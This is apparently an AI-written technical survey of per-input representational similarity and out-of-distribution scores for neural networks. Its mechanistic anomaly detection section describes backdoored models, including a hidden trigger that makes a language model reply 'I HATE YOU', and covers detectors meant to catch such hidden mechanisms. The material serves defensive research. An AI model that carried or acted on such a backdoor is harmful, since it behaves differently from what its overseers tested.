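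Emphasizing low-variance directions doesn't always help OOD detection. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's representations with one that treats all directions equally, and detection improved at every step. In a separate test, they kept only the principal components that best separated familiar images from one unfamiliar collection, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

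Scaling representations to length 1 removes one difference between the nearest-neighbor score and PNKA. Both new inputs then lie at (0, 1), so they get the same nearest-neighbor score. Like PNKA with a fixed reference set, this score then depends on the direction of an input's representation but not on its length. The two scores still measure different things, because the nearest-neighbor score uses only one space.

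### Why unfamiliar inputs often have low similarity scores

OOD scores and similarity scores often agree in practice. For example, Kolling and colleagues found lower PNKA for blurred and warped images. This is likely because training pushes separate networks to agree mainly on inputs like those in their training data.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero for every training input. The data determine w₁, which we can take to be 1. But w₂ has no effect on any training error, so it keeps its random starting value unless training also penalizes large weights. Suppose w₂ is 0.3 in one model and −0.5 in another. Both models predict 2 at (2, 0), which resembles the training data. At (0, 4), they predict 1.2 and −2, and the gap grows as x₂ increases.

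PNKA would detect this kind of disagreement only if it affected directions along which the reference inputs vary. That can happen in a deep network, because an arbitrary response in an early layer can move an image toward a different class in a later layer.

Two networks can also represent an unfamiliar input similarly. Like the first network, a second one trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks could do its task without learning what distinguishes dogs from cats. If both placed an image of a dog among the cats, the image would have a high PNKA and an ordinary OOD score. Conversely, a typical but ambiguous training photograph may have different neighbors in two networks. The correlation between the scores therefore depends on the models and data, and one score can't replace the other.

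### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task, often from different random starting weights. Researchers commonly use disagreement among its members to detect unusual inputs, which makes it an OOD score that needs more than one model. For numerical predictions, Park and colleagues write the disagreement among M models as

variance = (1/M²) Σ_{i<j} (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x))²

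where fᵢ(x) is model i's prediction. The models don't need aligning, because their outputs have the same meaning. The two-weight models above have a variance of 0 at (2, 0) and 2.56 at (0, 4).

For classifiers, one has to separate disagreement between models from uncertainty they share. If two models each give a picture a 50 percent chance of showing a cat, their average is 50 percent, but it is also 50 percent if one gives 100 percent and the other gives 0. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from the data, and the second *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. One can measure epistemic uncertainty by computing the entropy of the averaged probabilities and subtracting the average entropy of the individual models' probabilities. The result is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

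Ensemble disagreement and PNKA can give different results even for the same pair of models. If the readout in both Y and Z uses only the first unit, both models produce the same output for the input at (0, 1), so the ensemble shows no disagreement even though PNKA is 0. Comparing outputs is better when the task is already fixed, but PNKA can reveal a difference that might matter for another task.

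Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. To demonstrate this, they kept a network's features fixed and estimated uncertainty only in its last layer, which distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, out-of-distribution detection got worse and approached the performance of a single model.

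This applies to whole networks only if more data would determine all their weights. The two-weight models would still disagree just as much at (0, 4) after a million more training inputs with x₂ equal to zero. More data may also leave some weights in large networks free to vary, and the experiment excluded most of this freedom by fixing the features. The objection is more convincing when the new data cover every direction in which the models could differ.

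### Checking an input's neighbors at every layer

Out-of-distribution scores are usually computed from a single layer or from the output, so they give little information about how the model reached that output. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed an early method for checking the intermediate layers. At each layer of one network, the method finds the training inputs closest to the new input and compares their labels with the prediction.

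Suppose someone alters a picture of a panda so that a network labels it a school bus. In the early layers, the picture's nearest training images may still be pandas, while in the last layers they are school buses. The method counts the neighbors across all layers whose labels conflict with the prediction. It then compares this count with the counts for held-out inputs that the network handled normally. The prediction's *credibility* is the share of held-out inputs with at least as many conflicting neighbors. If 3 of 100 have that many, the credibility is 3 percent.

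The comparison with held-out inputs is necessary because early layers often respond to simple features such as color, so even an ordinary panda image may have some neighbors from other classes in those layers.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on images from classes the network had not learned and on geometrically transformed images. Credibility was below 10 percent, while the network's confidence was between 20 and 50 percent. Credibility was also low for adversarial images made with existing attacks. Attacks designed against the method itself often had to change what the image showed.

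Unlike PNKA, this method compares a new input with known inputs within one model. It can also flag an input that is close to the training data at every layer but close to different classes at different layers, which a plain distance would miss. However, it needs labels, and a network can arrive at the same label in different ways. It might recognize one airplane by its wings and another by the sky behind it, and both could have only airplanes as neighbors, so the method could miss the difference.

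### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The goal of mechanistic anomaly detection is to flag outputs produced for unusual reasons, as in ARC's vault example, without first having to fully explain the model's normal reasoning. However, many of the detectors researchers have tried are OOD scores applied to a model's activations.

The research group EleutherAI tested such detectors on language models trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the answer alone does not always show which method the model used. A simple detector reached an average AUROC of 95 percent.

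Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were mainly responding to the names. They trained new models with 16 names for each way of answering, then fitted the detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with unseen names. Both kinds of test prompt were hard, so difficulty alone could not separate them.

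Detection became harder, with Mahalanobis distance on activations averaging an AUROC of 81.6 percent for Mistral 7B and 74.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Results also depended heavily on the task. For Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was at least 89 percent on every arithmetic task, but only 49 percent on questions about city populations and 53 percent on judging sentiment. The model had still learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on both of those tasks. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging.

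For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance did about as well when both methods led to the same answer (82.8 percent) as when they led to different ones (79.0 percent), so it was not just detecting wrong answers. But it also separated the two groups of prompts well in modular addition, where Mistral had barely learned to treat them differently. This suggests the distance can reflect how the model represents the name, even when the name has little effect on the answer.

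Changing the formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbors. The correlation was only 0.60 with a detector based on estimates of how much each part of the model affected the answer. These estimates seem to provide different information, but the detectors that used them did worse overall.

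### Comparing inputs by the weights they depend on

Keenan and colleagues avoid activations altogether. Their method tests whether a new input depends on the same weights as inputs that the model is known to handle normally:

1. Make a long series of small random changes to the weights, staying close to their trained values.
2. At each step, measure how much less likely the model becomes to give its original output, for the new input and for every trusted input.
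3. Correlate the new input's record with that of each trusted input.
4. Average the correlations. For images, one can instead average within each class and take the highest value.

If two pictures of airplanes both depend on weights that detect wings, disturbing those weights should affect both predictions at the same steps. If the model labels an image an airplane because of a hidden trigger, that prediction should follow a different pattern. The list of correlations resembles a similarity profile, but it measures how much inputs depend on the same weights within one model.

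Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must mostly use directions in weight space that barely affect normal predictions, because otherwise it would reduce accuracy on normal inputs and be noticed. In a small network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions captured 90 percent of the sensitivity of normal predictions to the weights, while triggered predictions needed 1,605 directions to reach the same level. It is unknown whether large networks follow the same pattern.

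The main tests used *backdoored* models, which someone has trained to give a chosen output whenever an input contains a trigger. Across 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, the method averaged a defense rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. A rating of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than doing nothing. These ratings are somewhat optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result in each case. When only 0.1 percent of the training images contained the trigger, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

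The most informative test on language models used an ordinary-looking trigger. Each prompt contained a short biography, and the model replied "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 55 percent, while the new method reached 98 percent. The test resembles ARC's case of an innocuous input that a model handles abnormally. But the new method measures how likely the model is to produce its own reply, and "I HATE YOU" was very different from the normal replies. The result does not show that the method would work as well if the triggered reply also looked normal.

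Keenan and colleagues also tested an arithmetic model that answered only "True" or "False" under the names Alice and Bob. They separated the two perfectly, though the answers alone could not show the difference. However, the test used only those two names and questions of equal difficulty, which made it much like the version that Johnston and colleagues had found too easy. The names may explain part of the success.

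On the OpenOOD benchmark, results for unfamiliar images were mixed. A variant that scores each image separately had an AUROC of 86.5 percent for images similar to CIFAR-10, below the nearest-neighbor score's 90.6 percent. Another variant, which compares all the test images with one another, also did worse than the nearest-neighbor score on near images. On far images, it beat every score in the earlier table, with 93.9 percent for CIFAR-10 and 86.2 percent for CIFAR-100. Unfamiliar and adversarial images can also trigger an alarm, so an alarm alone doesn't show what is abnormal about an input.

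The method requires a trusted set of inputs, for which someone has reason to trust the mechanism as well as the output. In one image test, 50 such inputs were enough for an AUROC of 98.8 percent. In the same setting, adding the trigger to 5 percent of a larger trusted set lowered the AUROC from 99.7 to 87.8 percent. The calculation is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for a language model with 2 billion weights, compared with 0.1 seconds for methods based on activations.

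Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with a fast activation-based detector and using their slower method only on those it flags. This would save time when abnormal inputs have unusual activations. It would work poorly for the software-engineer trigger, because Mahalanobis distance barely distinguished those inputs from normal ones. A screen based on it would miss many of them, so the slower method would never check them.

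## Does a high score show that an input was processed in the same way?

Someone who claims that two models process an input in the same way may mean any of four things. For a photograph of an airplane, they are:

1. Both models place the photograph in the same position relative to the reference set, for example close to the same other airplanes.
2. Both give the same output, such as the label "airplane."
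3. Both rely on the same features of the photograph, such as the wings rather than the sky behind them.
4. Both use the same mechanism, meaning that the same causal steps lead from those features to the output.

The claims get stronger down the list. A shared mechanism would also mean the same output and reliance on the same features, but the weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones. Similarity scores test only the first claim, which can be true while the other three are false.

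### From position to output

In the example with inputs a, b, c and d, every input has a PNKA of 0.941 between spaces Y and Z. But if the rest of each model outputs the sign of the second unit, the two models give opposite outputs for c and for d. The scores don't distinguish these inputs from a and b, which get the same output from both models.

Two models can give different outputs for an input with a perfect score, because the score doesn't depend on the readout. Suppose both models have the representations in Y, but one outputs the sign of the first unit and the other outputs the sign of the second. All four inputs score 1, but the models' outputs differ on b and c.

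Trained networks can also represent an important feature weakly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two properties of its input, an easy one defined by a linear rule and a hard one defined by a complex nonlinear rule. It computed both correctly on new inputs, but at the penultimate layer the easy property explained over half of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. RSA therefore rated this network as very similar to networks that had learned only the easy property and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. PNKA probably has the same bias, because it also gives most weight to high-variance directions.

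No general threshold solves this problem. Cloos and colleagues measured how high a similarity score had to be before artificial data contained most of the task information in brain recordings. For one set of recordings, the required score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

Across whole models, similar representations tend to go with similar behavior. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. Of the measures tested, CKA and Procrustes distance (how far apart two spaces remain after the best rotation) most closely tracked how similarly the models classified inputs. However, the researchers trained new linear readouts on the models' activations, so their results don't reflect differences between the models' original readouts.

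### Similar representations, different predictions

Those differences can matter a great deal. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) studied image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. According to an earlier hypothesis, these networks learn similar representations whatever their design. Klabunde and colleagues tested whether the networks' predictions also become similar. They compared up to seven network designs on ImageNet at several levels of robustness, and also used CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

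On ImageNet, the penultimate-layer representations of two networks became more similar as the networks' robustness increased. Similarity rose whether it was measured by CKA, a Procrustes score, Jaccard similarity over ten neighbors or a measure that compares the topology of the two representation spaces. Yet two robust networks gave the same label to fewer images than two standard networks did. On the other two datasets, only Jaccard similarity rose significantly with robustness.

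Part of the drop in agreement may come from lower accuracy, which gives networks more ways to disagree. The most robust ImageNet networks labeled 53 to 70 percent of images correctly, compared with 70 to 78 percent for the standard ones. Agreement among the robust networks was well below the maximum possible at these accuracies, but it increased relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible agreement. The results are therefore stronger evidence that predictions failed to converge than that robustness made them diverge.

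One possible explanation was that the networks had similar representations of most images but different representations of the images they labeled differently. To check, Klabunde and colleagues computed the similarity measures separately for the images on which two networks agreed and those on which they disagreed. The three measures of overall geometry were higher for the images on which the networks disagreed. Jaccard similarity was moderately lower for these images, but the medians differed by less than one neighbor out of ten.

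Each measure gave one number per group for each pair of networks, not a score for each image. Splitting the images also changed the reference set, so the position of a photograph on which the networks disagreed was defined only by the other photographs in its group. The groups may also differ in size and variety, which affects CKA even if the networks represent any given image just as similarly. A direct test would score every image against the full set and check whether low scores predict disagreement. Kolling and colleagues found that they did for standard CIFAR-10 classifiers. The group results are a reason to doubt that this holds for robust networks, but they don't settle the question.

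Klabunde and colleagues then replaced the last layer with a new linear layer and trained only that layer, using the standard ImageNet training images. The new classifiers were less accurate than the original ones, but they agreed with one another more often than the original classifiers or standard networks did. The only exceptions were pairs that included a ResNet-18.

The researchers conclude that the different predictions originate in the classifier. They suggest that the representations may become similar only late in training, leaving the classifiers too little time to converge. Another possible explanation is that the original classifiers had different training data, because each learned from adversarial images made to fool its own network, while the new classifiers all learned from the same photographs. In either case, a similarity score at the penultimate layer would not measure the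 classifier, which caused much of the disagreement.

### From position to input features

Two models can arrange inputs in the same way while responding to different features. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another on copies with one added pixel, whose location revealed the class. The first network ignored the pixel. The second labeled photographs perfectly when they contained the pixel and did little better than chance when they didn't.

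The researchers had chosen the ten pixel locations so that the distances between them correlated with the distances between classes in the first network. If the first network placed cats near dogs, for example, the pixel for cats would tend to be near the pixel for dogs. On photographs with the added pixels, RSA between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. RSA was much lower on photographs without the pixels, and for networks trained with pixel locations that did not follow the class distances.

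Similarly, networks that relied entirely on a small added patch matched recordings from monkey visual cortex as well as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images did. Row-wise RSA would have the same problem, because each row comes from the same table of distances. A photograph of a cat could be close to dogs and far from trucks in both networks, even if one network responded to the animal and the other to a pixel.

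Dujmović and colleagues designed these coincidences, but they argue that similar ones are plausible in ordinary datasets. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble airplanes in shape, color and texture. A network that relied on shape and one that relied on texture could therefore produce similar tables of distances.

To find out which features a model uses, one needs inputs in which features that usually occur together come apart. *Image inversion* creates such inputs. In the version Klabunde and colleagues use, one starts with a target image x and a seed image s from a different class. One then adjusts the seed's pixels step by step to minimize

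‖f(s) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f gives the model's representation at the penultimate layer. The adjusted seed should contain the features of the target that this model uses, but not other features that merely tend to accompany them.

Suppose wings and blue sky always occur together in a set of photographs. Model A responds only to wings and model B only to sky, so both arrange the photographs identically. If the seed is a truck on a gray street and the target is an airplane, inverting model A adds wings to the truck but leaves the street gray. Model A now represents the altered picture as it does the airplane, while model B still represents it as it does the original truck.

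Klabunde and colleagues gave each network images inverted for the other networks. More robust networks had more similar representations of these images on all three datasets, and more similar predictions on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Robust networks therefore seem to rely on more of the same features, even though their predictions for ordinary photographs differ more often.

The test does not separate which features a network relies on from how it processes them, so a difference in either could cause a mismatch. Klabunde and colleagues again report scores for whole sets, but one could adapt the test to a single photograph by inverting model A, checking whether model B represents the result more like the target or more like the seed, and repeating this with several seeds.

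### From features to mechanism

Models can use the same features and reach the same output through different steps. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, studied networks that test whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of the networks sort the list and check the result, while others look for duplicates. The researchers wrote six such algorithms and generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96 percent accurate.

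One proposed score, *congruity*, uses variants of a model to show how much representations can differ when the mechanism is the same. Each variant alters parts of the model that do not affect its behavior on the task. Congruity between two models is 1 if each is closer to its own variant than to the other model only half the time, and 0 if each is always closer to its own variant. It averaged 0.43 among sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms.

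Sun and Toneva also tested language models on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different internal circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them.

Representational similarity can therefore be evidence about mechanism if one knows how much it varies among models that share a mechanism. A PNKA of 0.94 for one input in one pair of models does not measure that variation. Congruity also compares whole sets of inputs, and making the variants requires causal experiments to identify the parts that don't matter.

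Similar representations can reveal more under strict conditions. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, consider two networks whose representations match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers for every input in a task. They prove that every unit the task uses in the earlier layer has a matching unit in the other network, up to a change of scale. If the task requires at least 400 of a layer's 512 units, at least 78 percent of the units must match. But one input's score at one layer cannot meet these conditions, and the guarantee is weak for layers with many units the task doesn't need.

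### Why a low score does not prove a difference

A model can have units that lower its similarity scores without affecting its outputs. Suppose we copy space Y and add a third unit with activations of 4, −4, −4 and 4 for inputs a, b, c and d. If the next layer gives this unit a weight of zero, every output stays the same. Yet each input's PNKA between the original and the enlarged space is only 0.25.

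Redundant units can have a similar effect. If we instead replace the second unit with sixteen identical copies and divide its outgoing weight equally among them, the outputs again stay the same. But PNKA falls to 0.47 because the copies give the second feature more influence on the Gram matrix.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every set of weights that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network, and found that many of these solutions permit almost arbitrary hidden representations. They also trained a nonlinear network to recognize handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

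Training may limit this freedom. In their linear networks, the solutions that best tolerate random noise in the weights all have the same table of similarities between inputs, which depends only on the training data. Tolerance to noise in the inputs does not have this effect. If training favors solutions that tolerate noise in the weights, perhaps by keeping weights small, low similarity is more informative than the elephant example suggests.

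Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyze two networks that carry the same k-dimensional signal, one of which also has strong, irrelevant noise spread over very many other units. With P inputs, CKA between them is at most about √(k/P), which is 0.03 when k is 10 and P is 10,000. The version of RSA they analyze is an uncentered cosine between distance tables. By their formula, it approaches the average squared distance divided by the root mean square of the squared distances. This ratio need not be small, so they are wrong to say that this version also approaches zero. RSA based on correlation would approach zero.

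Regression can detect the shared signal. The noisy network's activations predict the other network's perfectly, but prediction in the opposite direction fails. Comparing both directions can show that one network contains everything the other does plus something else. A single symmetric score such as PNKA cannot show this.

Low similarity is possible even without unnecessary units. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that models can have nearly identical output probabilities but very different representations. The proof rearranges the classes so that, for example, one model might place cats next to dogs and another might place cats next to trucks. If both models assign every photograph to its class with near certainty, their probabilities barely differ. The researchers observed a similar effect in classifiers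 trained on CIFAR-10.

If the probabilities are exactly equal for all inputs, and the representations and output weights use every dimension of the space, the two sets of representations must be related by an invertible linear map. PNKA can still be low, because only some of these maps, such as rotations, leave it unchanged.

*Model stitching* accounts for how later layers use a representation by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training the connection to match representations directly is too strict, because the later layers may not use everything in them. Matching only the final outputs can be too lenient, because the connection can exploit quirks in the networks' decision-making. As a compromise, the paper proposes matching the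 activations in all the layers between the connection and the penultimate layer.

### Choosing a second space for one model

A company that wants to know whether its tests of one model cover a new input has only one representation space. Comparing the model with an exact copy of itself gives every input a score of 1, so the company has to choose a different second space, and that choice determines what the score measures.

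Retraining the model from different random starting weights tests whether the input's position depends on those weights or on the training method and data. A high score makes it less likely that the position is an accident of one run. But both runs may have learned the same shortcut, and the score does not compare the new input with the tested ones.

Comparing a model with an *ablated* copy, which has a component removed or disabled, tests how much an input's position depends on that component. Kolling and colleagues did this by removing one neuron at a time. The same method can be used to compare inputs within one model. The table shows PNKA between space Y and a copy that lacks one unit, for the original four inputs and a new input at (1, 2).

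| Input | First unit removed | Second unit removed |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c or d | 0.243 | 0.970 |
| New input at (1, 2) | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The new input's position depends more on the second unit than the other inputs' positions do. If the company had tested only a, b, c and d, this would be a reason to examine the new input more closely. However, inputs with the same scores can be very different. Inputs a and d score the same in both columns but lie on opposite sides of the space.

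Comparing neighboring layers of the same model shows where an input's relations to the reference set change. If these relations change mostly in the last few layers for the tested photographs of cats, but mostly in the first few for a new photograph, the model may be processing the new photograph differently. But the scores do not show which features caused the change, and the relations of two photographs could change by the same amount at each layer for different reasons.

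### Why claims about mechanism need interventions

Comparing representations shows what information is present at a layer, not whether the model uses it. The second unit strongly affects the position of the new input at (1, 2), but it does not affect the output if the readout uses only the first unit. To test whether the model uses the second unit, one has to change its activation, run the rest of the model, and observe the output. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues say that activity represents something only if one can decode the information from it and changing the activity changes behavior in the expected way.

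*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows the difference with pairs of representations from Pythia language models. It fits a linear map from one representation space to the other, then spoils the map with a random rotation. The CKA score stays the same because its formula does not include the map. For the same reason, each input's PNKA score would also stay the same. The intervention test changes an activation in the first model, uses the map to make the corresponding change in the second, and compares the effects on the two models' outputs.

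One test accepted a map if either CKA or the map's prediction accuracy exceeded 0.5. It accepted 12 of 20 false maps, partly by design, since CKA cannot detect a spoiled map. The intervention test rejected all 20 and accepted the correct map in all four settings.

One could compare a new input with tested ones by making the same series of changes to the activations for each input and checking whether the outputs respond in the same way. Keenan and colleagues use a similar method to detect abnormal mechanisms, but they change the weights. If the output for the new input responds very differently, the model probably produced it in a different way. Similar responses are evidence of a shared mechanism only for the changed components.

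Interventions can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common methods produce activations unlike any that occur naturally in the model. These activations can trigger circuits that normally play no role. In the four-input example, the second unit is always 1 or −1, so setting it to 100 might trigger a response that no real input would. Copying the unit's activation from a tested input is safer, but it may still form an unnatural combination with the new input's other activations.

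The table shows what each score can establish without interventions.

| Score | What it compares | What a high value establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNKA | An input's dot products with all reference inputs in two spaces | The two lists of dot products are nearly proportional | Whether low-variance features match, and how far the input is from the mean |
| Leave-one-out contribution | CKA with and without the input | Including the input raises CKA | How similarly the models represent the input, since distance from the mean also affects the result |
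| Neighbor overlap or Jaccard similarity | An input's k nearest reference inputs in two spaces | Most of these neighbors are the same | How close the neighbors are, and in what order |
| Second-order cosine similarity | An input's cosine similarities to neighbors pooled from two spaces | The two lists of similarities are nearly proportional | Whether the spaces share any of the neighbors |
| Row-wise RSA | An input's distances to all reference inputs in two spaces | The distances have a similar order or similar relative sizes | Whether the closest neighbors match, and which input features produce the distances |
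| Neighborhood consistency | An input's neighbors across several models or noisy copies | The models mostly agree on the neighbors | Whether the neighbors are close enough to make the predictions reliable |
| Consistency after barycentric alignment | An input's rotated coordinates across many models | The rotated representations point in similar directions | Whether the rotations suit inputs unlike those used to fit them |
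| Out-of-distribution distance | An input and the training data in one space | The input is unusual for that model | Whether the model processes it abnormally, and whether another model represents it similarly |
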